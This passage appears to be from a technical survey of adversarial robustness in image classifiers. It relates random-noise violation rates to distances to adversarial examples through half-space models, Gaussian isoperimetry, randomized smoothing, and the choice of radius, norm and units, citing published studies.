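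They then applied the formula to rounding. Storing an image with fewer brightness levels changes each pixel by a small, roughly uniformly distributed amount, much like a random draw from an ℓ∞ box. The formula predicts how many bits per pixel value VGG-19 needs to keep its answer, and the prediction was good on 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Most pictures kept their label with as few as 3 bits, although they looked visibly worse.

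The formula was less accurate for noise added only to nearly white pixels. Across 30,000 pictures, the ratio of noise length to adversarial length mostly stayed within the predicted range of √d/2 to 2√d, but it could exceed that range for pictures with a lot of white, so the network withstood more noise than predicted. White areas are often background, and Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the network's boundary is then not randomly oriented relative to the noise, although the prediction assumes it is.

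These networks are now about a decade old, but more recent tests also support the half-space model for most images, with some clear exceptions. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on 1,000 test images. For each image, they found an adversarial direction with PGD, drew 100 random directions, and gradually rotated each random direction into the adversarial one while keeping the length fixed. A flat boundary would produce a sudden switch from right answers to wrong ones at a certain angle, and they saw this for most images. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the turn.

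A small group of images, however, lie so close to the boundary that random changes of the same length as the attack also fool the classifier. In the half-space model, an image whose boundary is at a Euclidean distance of 0.02 has a V of about 13% in the ℓ∞ box with ε = 8/255. An average violation rate over a test set can therefore come almost entirely from a few such images.

Yuezhang and Wei also used the model to explain why a randomised defence looks stronger than it is. Before classifying an image, the defence passes it through an image generator that adds random noise and then removes it. PGD attacks computed for two different sets of random numbers had an average correlation of only 0.08, so an attack computed for one set mostly pointed in the wrong direction for the other. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% when the attacker did not know the random numbers and 23.7% when the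 attacker did.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the shape of the boundary in two CIFAR-10 architectures, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, each with and without adversarial training. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the class, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. On the ordinary ResNet-50, 98 of the 100 images were within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 of the boundary, and for 89 of them the boundary was still within that distance along the tenth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary further out, and 72 images had no crossing within 0.5.

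An exactly flat boundary could not produce this result, because the first direction would lie along w and every direction at right angles to it would run parallel to the boundary and never meet it. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine useful directions, one for each competing class, so finding 50 means that the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature, using a formula that they say corrects errors in earlier work, and found that it was notably larger within the directions from the search than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. The flat model therefore describes what random noise meets better than what an attacker exploits, and it fits adversarially trained networks best.

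This bending need not make V large. If 50 flat boundaries each cut off a share of 10^−100 of the box, together they cut off at most 50 times that. But when Paiton and colleagues sampled random directions only within the space spanned by the 50 directions, at least 40% of those they tried on the ordinary network reached the boundary within the valid range of pixel values. For one image, such random directions met the boundary at an average distance of 0.093, less than a tenth of the typical length of a uniform draw from the box with ε = 8/255.

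## What does a non-zero violation rate say about the nearest violation?

In the half-space model, the violation rate determines the distance to the nearest violation, because both depend only on where the flat boundary lies. A real network's violating set can have any shape, but by concentration of measure, a violation rate large enough to measure still limits how far away the nearest violation can be.

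### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The sharpest result of this kind is for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to each input coordinate. Let E be the set of inputs that the network gets wrong, and let μ be the share of noisy copies of one image that fall in E. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, is

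P(a noisy copy lies within t of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

Distances here are Euclidean, and E can have any shape. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. If its boundary is at distance a from the image, E has probability μ = Φ(−a/σ), and widening E by t moves the boundary t closer to the image. Widening any other set with the same probability by t increases its probability at least as much.

The right-hand side reaches one half at t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If μ is below one half, the median noisy copy therefore lies within

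−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. Take σ = 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.23, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.48. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√d, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10.

A similar bound holds for the violation rate V in an ℓ∞ box. If z₁, …, z_d are independent standard normal numbers, then setting xᵢ = ε(2Φ(zᵢ) − 1) gives a uniform draw from the box, because Φ turns a standard normal number into a uniform one between 0 and 1. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map stretches distances by at most a factor of ε√(2/π), or about 0.80ε. At least half of normal draws are within −Φ⁻¹(V) of a point that the map sends to a violation, so at least half of the points in the box are within −0.80εΦ⁻¹(V) of a violation.

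| Share of random inputs that fail | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | Uniform draws, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Typical length of the noise (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 1.00 |

The first five rows give the greatest possible distance from the median random input to its nearest violation. This maximum grows very slowly as the violation rate falls, only tripling when the rate drops from 1% to 10⁻¹².

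These distances are Euclidean, and the result changes when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to ℓ∞ and other norms. When the noise has the same standard deviation σ on every coordinate, the bound is again −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and an error set that depends on a single coordinate attains it. At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, an ℓ∞ attacker might need to change a pixel value by 0.23, or 59 of the 255 grey levels. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 coordinates, changing each by about one grey level is enough. A 1% error rate therefore guarantees a short Euclidean attack from most noisy copies, but not a small ℓ∞ one.

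### Noisy copies and the clean image

The inequality applies to the median noisy copy, not to the original image. Suppose a network correctly classifies every input within a distance of 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies every input beyond it. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length above 5.71 about 1% of the time, so μ is 1%. The median noisy copy, at distance 5.54, is only 0.17 from an error, which satisfies the inequality. The clean image is 5.71 from its nearest error, about 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts.

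For the clean image, the formula relies on the flatness condition that Fawzi, Franceschi and their colleagues imposed. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested how well this fits image classifiers of the time.

The experiment used three CIFAR-10 networks, trained on clean images, noisy images and adversarial examples, and two ImageNet networks, trained on clean and noisy images. For each test image, it measured the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified. Under the half-space model, the nearest error is then 2.33σ from the clean image. The experiment then ran PGD from the clean image and recorded the distance to the closest error found. For most images, this distance was close to the predicted 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

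The formula fits individual images less well. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attack found an error at 0.159, while the published prediction was 0.081. One of the published figures is probably a misprint, because the formula gives 0.115 for the stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04.

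Ford and colleagues also drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked each copy with PGD and took the median distance to an error. In all five networks, this distance was close to the greatest that the inequality allows. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had increased the distance mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

They also report an exception, an adversarially trained network for the MNIST digits that resisted small ℓ∞ changes better than an ordinary one but was less accurate in noise (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). This kind of network can learn to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes to every pixel at once and makes the boundary far from flat.

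Later work approached the link from the other end, starting with a known adversarial example and asking how often noise would reveal it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that if a flat boundary is at distance a, a uniform draw from a Euclidean ball of radius r crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − a²/r²)^(d/2)

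Attacks on a standard ResNet-50 succeeded for 94.2% of ImageNet pictures. Only 2.5% of those pictures changed class under any of 2,000 random changes per picture, even though the random changes were up to ten times as long as the attack.

This is compatible with the results of Ford and colleagues. For a CIFAR-10 image with a flat decision boundary 0.23 away, noise of length 5.54, 24 times that distance, causes an error 1% of the time. Noise ten times as long as the distance causes an error about once in 65 million samples. Whether random testing reveals the nearby error depends almost entirely on the size of the noise.

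Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. Noise up to ten times the length of the attack fooled the networks on 41% of the attackable test images. For an exactly flat boundary, their theorem limits the chance for any one image to about 1 in 5,000, even with 2,000 tries. An attack that overestimated the distance to the boundary by about 60% would explain the difference, as would the bends in the boundary that Paiton and colleagues measured.

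Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved robustness to attack, whereas Sutton and colleagues saw no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy. Their architectures and tasks differ, so the results may not conflict. Neither group found that noise training removes adversarial examples. After training at σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network from Ford and colleagues had 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images, so its test error rate was still high enough for the inequality to imply nearby errors.

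### No error in 20 million samples

An isoperimetric inequality can also apply to the data instead of to noise around one image. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a problem with an exactly known data distribution. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must decide which sphere it came from.

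"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers that was trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD was then run on the surface of the sphere, so that every point it reached was a legitimate input with a known right answer. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

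If errors cover a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d, and it is greatest when all the errors lie in one cap. No errors in 10 million tests on the inner sphere means that μ is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence, and at that rate the bound is 0.22. The trained network's errors were therefore not much closer than those of the best possible network with the same error rate. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, one with 29 million parameters, and all of them stayed near the bound whenever their error rate was large enough to measure.

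A simpler network can be right on almost every input and still be badly wrong in places. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the 500 values were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. The errors in the αᵢ average out on a random point because its length is spread over all 500 coordinates, but an attacker can move the point along the few coordinates with the worst αᵢ.

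Errors also became harder to find in lower dimensions. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found none.

Much of this may not transfer to photographs. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of MNIST images and is at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of 1.3. The digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a small test error does not force errors to be close to most images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reached the same conclusion from image datasets. Prescott and colleagues then estimated that concentration alone would allow a CIFAR-10 classifier with a small fixed error rate to be robust on more than 93% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

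### A tiny rate with a violation next door

The inequalities convert a violation rate into an upper bound on the distance to the nearest violation, but no similar argument gives a lower bound. A violating set can have zero volume and still lie arbitrarily close to the image. For example, a network can compute |x₁ − a| by adding two units, max(0, x₁ − a) and max(0, a − x₁). If this is the margin and a tie counts as a violation, the property fails only on the hyperplane x₁ = a. If the margin is instead the sum of |xᵢ − aᵢ| over all coordinates, the property fails only at a single point. V is 0 in both cases, however close the hyperplane or the point is to the clean image.

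An ordinary network's margin is continuous, so its violations can have zero volume only if they are all ties. But a positive V sets no lower bound on the distance to the nearest violation either. For example, if the margin is |x₁ − a| − h, the violations form a slab of thickness 2h around x₁ = a. When the slab is inside the box, V is h/ε, which can be arbitrarily small for any value of a.

A violating region can also be thick in every direction and have almost no volume. For example, a violating ball of radius ε/2 in the CIFAR-10 box, with its surface almost touching the clean image, takes up about 10⁻⁵³¹⁵ of the box. The half-space example with equal weights had a far higher violation rate, about 10⁻⁵⁴⁷, but its nearest violation was 28ε away.

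The gap remains when we measure violations by the probability of real inputs instead of by volume. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends earlier results that apply even to classifiers with no ordinary test errors. If an attacker can change an input of one class into a real input of the other, no classifier can classify both inputs correctly and also withstand the attack.

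### Randomized smoothing

There is one well-known way to get a worst-case guarantee from a rate, but it requires replacing the classifier. Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier f and defines a new one, g, by majority vote: g(x) is the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. Suppose that f gives a share μ of the noisy copies of x some class other than the winning one, with μ below one half. The vote then stays the same for every change to x with a Euclidean length below

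R = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The proof looks for the worst classifier that has the same μ. An attacker adds a change δ, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The attacker wants as many noisy copies as possible to fall in the error set after the move, while the error set's share before the move is fixed at μ. At a point z, the move multiplies the noise density by

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst error set therefore consists of the points farthest in that direction, and it is a half-space. Before the move, its boundary is −Φ⁻¹(μ) standard deviations from the centre. The move brings it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer, so the error rate rises to

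Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ‖δ‖/σ)

This is below one half when ‖δ‖ < −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Because no other error set is worse, the result holds whatever the shape of f's boundary.

For example, if σ = 0.25 and 1% of noisy copies get a different class, no change shorter than 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 can alter the vote. The noise itself has a typical length of 97 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The isoperimetric inequality uses the same formula to show that the median noisy copy is at most 0.58 from an error of f, whereas here it gives a lower bound of 0.58 on the distance from the clean image to a change in g's class. The guarantee does not cover f, which may fail on a far shorter change.

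Smoothing lowers accuracy because f has to recognise very noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier classified 67% of images correctly and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it classified 44% correctly and had a certified radius of at least 3 on 12%.

The rate μ also has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, that only shows that μ is below about 7 in 100,000, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. A smaller μ would give a larger radius, but confirming it would take many more samples.

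### Limits for ℓ∞ balls

The largest ℓ∞ box that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius R with the same centre has radius R/√d. A certified Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness to changes of up to 2.3 grey levels per colour value on CIFAR-10, and a third of a grey level on a 224 by 224 image. Certifying 8 grey levels on the larger image would take a Euclidean radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that requires a noise level σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of pixel values.

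Changing the noise does not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric distribution. The sum of this noise over all d coordinates has standard deviation σ√d, while an attacker who moves every coordinate by t shifts the sum by td. A t of order σ/√d is therefore enough to flip the vote of a classifier that depends on the sum. The certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, and Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best choice. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) found the same limit for every smoothing method that uses only the rate at which f is right under noise.

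Uniform noise on a box, the noise used to compute V, does much worse. If the attacker moves a box of radius b by t in every coordinate, the old and new boxes share a fraction (1 − t/2b)^d of their volume. The violation rate in the old box does not constrain the rate in the rest of the new one, so the vote can flip once the shared fraction falls below one half, which happens before t reaches 2b/d. For CIFAR-10 with b = 8 grey levels, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 0.0053 grey levels, even if V is exactly zero. Certifying a radius of 8 grey levels would require b to be more than 12,000 grey levels, on a scale that ends at 255.

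Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. If σ can grow in proportion to √d, the ℓ∞ radius need not shrink. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this in CIFAR-10 images at several resolutions, where the certified radii grew with resolution at σ = 0.12. But when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the Euclidean radii were about the same and the ℓ∞ radii fell almost as fast as the formula predicts. Larger images usually come with harder tasks, which need the extra information.

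Dimension also limits Euclidean radii, though less severely. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on an earlier result that caps the radius at roughly 5/√d times the length of the noise when the noise is symmetric about the origin. Gaussian noise has length σ√d, so the cap is about 5σ in any dimension. The cap shrinks as d grows only if the length of the noise stays fixed.

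*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explains that radii can be larger when they are computed from more information about f than a single rate, but one early method of this kind was 100 times slower. Most recent progress has come from better classifiers and certificates that need less computation. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier, as is now common. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast.

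The certificates remain statistical. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), their error rate is usually below 0.1%, which is still too high for security-critical uses, and they usually require thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. *LipNeXt* instead builds networks with a proven limit on how fast their outputs can change, which gives certificates without sampling, and extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters.

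## How much does the violation rate depend on the radius, the norm and the units?

A violation rate depends on the size and shape of the region chosen and on the coordinates used to measure its volume. In thousands of dimensions, changing any of these can turn a rate too small for any test to detect into an obvious one, even if the network stays the same.

### A sweep of the radius

Take the linear classifier with equal weights again, and let r be the radius of the smallest ℓ∞ box that reaches the boundary. If every weight is 1, the margin at the image is rd. In a box k times as large, a random draw changes the margin by a nearly normal amount with standard deviation kr√(d/3), so

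V ≈ Φ(−rd / (kr√(d/3))) = Φ(−√(3d)/k)

The radius r cancels, leaving only the multiple k and the dimension d. The value of √(3d) is 96 for CIFAR-10 and 672 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Box radius, in multiples of r | V at d = 3,072 | V at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | about 10^−547 | about 10^−26,717 |
| 16 | 10^−9 | about 10^−385 |
| 41 | 1% | about 10^−60 |
| 96 | 16% | about 10^−12 |
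| 289 | 37% | 1% |
| 672 | 44% | 16% |

The row for k = 2 repeats the exact values from the earlier example because the normal approximation is poor that far out in the tail. An attacker succeeds in every row after the first. Depending on the radius, the violation rate for the same classifier and image can be almost anything between 0 and 50%.

The radii at which V becomes measurable may also be too large to be meaningful. If r is 2 grey levels, V reaches 1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 82 grey levels. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found two CIFAR-10 images of different classes that differ by at most 0.27 of the pixel scale, or 69 grey levels, in every colour value. A box with a radius of 82 grey levels can therefore contain an image whose correct class is different. For the larger image, with the same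 r, V would reach 1% only at a radius of 578 grey levels, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 255.

### What a curve adds

In the half-space model, one measurable violation rate V determines the rate at every other radius. For example, if V is 1% at a radius of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and the weights are equal, then r is 8/41, or about 0.2 grey levels. Measuring the full curve is still useful because real networks may not fit the model. If the boundary is flat, Φ⁻¹(V) plotted against 1/ε is a straight line through the origin, so a bend in the line is evidence of curvature.

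Averages over a test set hide this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly:

| ε | Uniform noise changes the answer | PGD changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.29% | 65.09% |
| 8/255 | 0.70% | 93.67% |
| 16/255 | 2.74% | 99.95% |

A flat boundary with a rate of 0.70% at 8/255 would give about 1 in 2 million at 4/255 and 11% at 16/255. The measured averages change much more slowly. A mixture of images would explain this, with most of the average coming from a few that lie very close to the boundary, like those that Yuezhang and Wei found. (*PRBench* also measured a fall in robustness to noise as the radius grows.)

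When margins vary widely across images, the ranking of two networks by average V can reverse as the radius grows. Suppose network A has almost no margin on 1% of its images, so that half of the random draws around them fail, and a boundary too far away to reach on the rest. Its average V is 0.5% at every radius. Network B has the same attack radius r for every image. B has a lower average V than A until the box radius passes 37r, and a higher one after that. Yet an attacker with a radius of 2r breaks all of B's images and only 1% of A's.

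Measures of worst-case robustness have the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed plotting the share of inputs that an attacker can break against the radius, instead of reporting it at a single radius. Risse and colleagues then compared four robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks under attack. The adversarially trained network had the lowest error of the four at radius 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). A network trained with a loss that bounds the worst case went from the third-lowest error (43%) to the lowest (73%).

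They also proved that for any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust than the second at every radius in one set and less robust at every radius in the other. They surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences, and 12 reported results at a single radius. In 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* still had to argue that robustness evaluation should be based on the curve.

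### The same radius in different norms

An ε of 8/255 gives very different amounts of noise in different balls. For a flat boundary, the relevant quantity is the standard deviation of one coordinate, because multiplying it by ‖w‖₂ gives the standard deviation of the movement along w. The table compares five kinds of noise at d = 3,072. Its last two columns give the largest shift an attacker can cause, measured in standard deviations of the random movement.

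| Noise | Standard deviation of one coordinate | Radius that matches the box at 8/255 | Attacker's reach, equal weights | Attacker's reach, one nonzero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ box | ε/√3 | 0.031 | 96 | 1.7 |
| ℓ2 ball | ε/√(d + 2) | 1.00 | 55 | 55 |
| Surface of the ℓ2 ball | ε/√d | 1.00 | 55 | 55 |
| ℓ1 ball | about √2 × ε/d | 39 | 39 | 2,173 |
| Gaussian | σ | σ = 0.018 | no limit | no limit |

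If the radii match in this sense and no small group of weights dominates, all five kinds of noise give nearly the same V. But V doesn't measure the attack radius, which depends on the norm. The 96 in the sweep above becomes 55 for the ℓ2 ball and 39 for the ℓ1 ball, so V reaches 1% at 24 and 17 times the attack radius, respectively, instead of 41. In an ℓ1 ball, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight. If the weights point in a random direction, the largest is usually well above the typical size, and Franceschi and colleagues showed that the ratio between the noise radius and the attack radius then grows like √(2d ln d), which is 222 for CIFAR-10.

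When d is large, noise on the surface of the ball gives almost the same V as noise inside it, because nearly all the volume is near the surface. But a rate of exactly zero on the surface does not exclude violations inside. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so a network that misclassifies even a small neighbourhood, at any distance, has a positive rate.

Rankings can also depend on the norm. Risse and colleagues proved that changing the norm only rescales the radius axis of a linear classifier's robustness curve, but the scaling factor differs between classifiers. The curves of two linear classifiers may therefore cross in one norm but not in another. Among the trained networks they compared, one was more robust than another at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

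A radius can be judged small or large by comparing it with the distance between classes. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance that Risse and colleagues found between images of different classes was 0.27 in ℓ∞, 3.61 in ℓ2 and 131 in ℓ1. The matched radii in the table are 12%, 28% and 30% of these distances. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.88 for MNIST digits and 0.07 for German traffic signs, so a radius of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits but impossible for the signs.

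Even within the same ℓ∞ box, the violation rate depends on the sampling distribution. At a radius of 16/255, Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 failed on 2.8% of uniform draws, 4.7% of Gaussian draws and 4.9% of draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. When they trained a mixture of Gaussians to cause as many errors as possible within the box, the rate rose to 23.7%. AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image. Wang and colleagues also proved that the highest failure rate over all possible distributions equals the attacker's success rate, because a distribution can put all of its probability on one adversarial example.

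### Clipping to valid pixel values

The earlier calculations ignored the limits of the pixel scale, which cut off part of the box around an image with very dark or very bright pixels. Testers commonly either draw uniformly from the valid part of the box, or draw from the whole box and reset any value outside the range to the nearest limit. The first method brightens a completely black pixel by ε/2 on average, and the second by ε/4.

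These small shifts are all in the same direction, so they add up. For an entirely black CIFAR-10 image and the equal-weight classifier at k = 2, with a margin that falls as pixels get brighter, V is about 10^−547 over the whole box, which includes impossible images. Over the valid part it is 50%, because the average draw lands exactly on the boundary. Under resetting it is less than 10^−340. If the margin falls as pixels get darker instead, the valid part contains no violations and an attack is impossible.

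Most of an MNIST image is black background, unlike most photographs, and the customary radius for MNIST is as large as 0.3. Two teams that both report "uniform noise at ε = 0.3" may have measured different things.

### How a tolerated share shrinks the radius

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an image as passing if at most a share ρ of the perturbations around it cause an error. For a flat boundary and an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the violating inputs form a spherical cap, the slice of the ball beyond the boundary. Let v be the distance from the centre to the boundary at which this cap holds exactly a share ρ of the ball's volume. The image then passes if and only if the boundary is at least v away, which is equivalent to allowing no errors in a ball of radius v.

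In high dimension, the position of a random point along any one direction is nearly normal with standard deviation ε/√d, which gives

v ≈ εΦ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d

| Tolerated share ρ | v at d = 5 | v at d = 3,072 | v at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79ε | 0.042ε | 0.006ε |
| 10^−6 | 0.99ε | 0.086ε | 0.012ε |
| 10^−12 | almost ε | 0.13ε | 0.018ε |

A tolerance of 1% keeps most of the radius with five inputs, but less than a hundredth of it with the inputs of a large photograph. The column for five inputs uses the exact volume of the cap, since the approximation fails there.

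Robey and colleagues use the result to study how much accuracy is lost by requiring robustness. In their model each class is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the two class means are μ and −μ. Suppose the classes are equally common, μ has length 2 and ε is 1. Without a robustness requirement, the best classifier misclassifies Φ(−2), or 2.3%, of inputs. If an attacker may move each input by ε, the error of the best linear classifier is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. With a tolerance of 1%, the error is Φ(−(2 − v)), which is 11.3% at d = 5, 2.5% at d = 3,072 and 2.3% at d = 150,528.

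For any fixed ρ above zero, the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, whereas for ρ = 0 it stays constant. Robey and colleagues call this "a blessing of high dimensions". They argue that worst-case training gives up accuracy to guard against a few rare perturbations, and that a model allowed to ignore these loses almost no accuracy. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the result.

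The same formula supports a much less favourable reading. The extra error vanishes because v vanishes, so the classifier has very little to satisfy in high dimension. Keeping half of the radius on CIFAR-10 would require setting ρ to about 10^−194, which no sampling method could check. The benefit is real if the perturbations are random, but the requirement is very weak for anyone who wants protection within the radius ε.

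Their experiments are consistent with both interpretations. The training method draws random perturbations from an ℓ∞ box and minimises the average loss over the worst of them.

| CIFAR-10 network (ε = 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Images with at most 1% of noisy copies wrong | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
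| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their network kept nearly all of its clean accuracy and had the best score for noise, but it had the lowest accuracy under attack of the ten networks they compared. The pattern was weaker on MNIST, where their method reached 26.03% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.01% for ordinary training and 94.45% for PGD training.

### Volume depends on the coordinates

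Suppose an input can range from 1 to 100 and the property fails whenever it is below 10. On a linear scale, the failing values cover 9 of 99 units, so V is 9%. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, so V is 50%. The network, the region and the set of violating inputs are the same. If the property fails only when five such inputs are all below 10, V is about 6 in a million on the linear scale and 3.1% on the logarithmic one.

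Changing units, such as from metres to feet, does not change the violation rate over a fixed region, because it multiplies the violating volume and the total volume by the same factor. It can change the rate over a norm ball, because rescaling only some input variables changes the region that a ball of a given radius covers. Whether a fixed region contains a violation does not depend on the coordinates, as long as they describe the same inputs.

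The violation rate for images also depends on the units. Digital images usually store brightness on a curved scale, on which the amount of light is roughly the stored value to the power 2.2. Within 8 grey levels of a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, draws that are uniform in the amount of light are on average 0.2 grey levels brighter than draws that are uniform in the stored value. That difference is invisible, but summed over 3,072 equally weighted inputs it is 2.4 standard deviations of the sum. A violation rate of 1% in stored values becomes about 53% if the boundary lies on the bright side, and about one in a million if it lies on the dark side.

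This is an old objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that cases we cannot tell apart deserve equal probability. John Maynard Keynes, who gave the rule its name, discussed a substance whose volume per unit of mass lies between 1 and 3. Weighting these volumes equally puts half of the probability between 1 and 2. But the substance's density lies between 1/3 and 1, and weighting the densities equally puts half of the probability on volumes between 1 and 1.5, even though we know nothing more about the substance.

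The objection no longer applies when the source of the noise is known. For example, V measured in stored values describes the rounding errors that Franceschi and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers usually leave the assessor to justify a distribution case by case, and that this is often infeasible.

### Critical radii

One way to avoid weighting the inside of the region is to report, for each image, the largest radius at which the property holds everywhere. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call this the critical ε and recommend reporting its distribution over many images. The critical ε still depends on the norm and the scale of the inputs, but not on the probability distribution chosen within the ball. V rises above zero when the radius exceeds the critical ε.

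They computed lower bounds on it for 12 fully connected MNIST networks, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. They ran a yes-or-no verifier at radii from a grid of 200, using a form of binary search to choose each radius. The ranking of two networks again depended on the radius. At 0.012, one network had no violations around any of its images and the other was safe for 93% of them. At 0.04, the first was safe for 49% and the second for 66%.

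For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, which would let a small sample of images represent many. This is fairly weak evidence because the test used at most 100 images per network. Most of the adversarially trained networks examined later did not fit a log-normal distribution. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Images that were fragile for one network were often fragile for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

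The main drawback is the amount of computation. With two queries running at a time, the search needed about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per image, for small networks on a small dataset. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier did not resolve any query for 30% of the test images, and this rose to 62% after training with PGD. Bosman and colleagues therefore dropped their CIFAR-10 networks from the main analysis.

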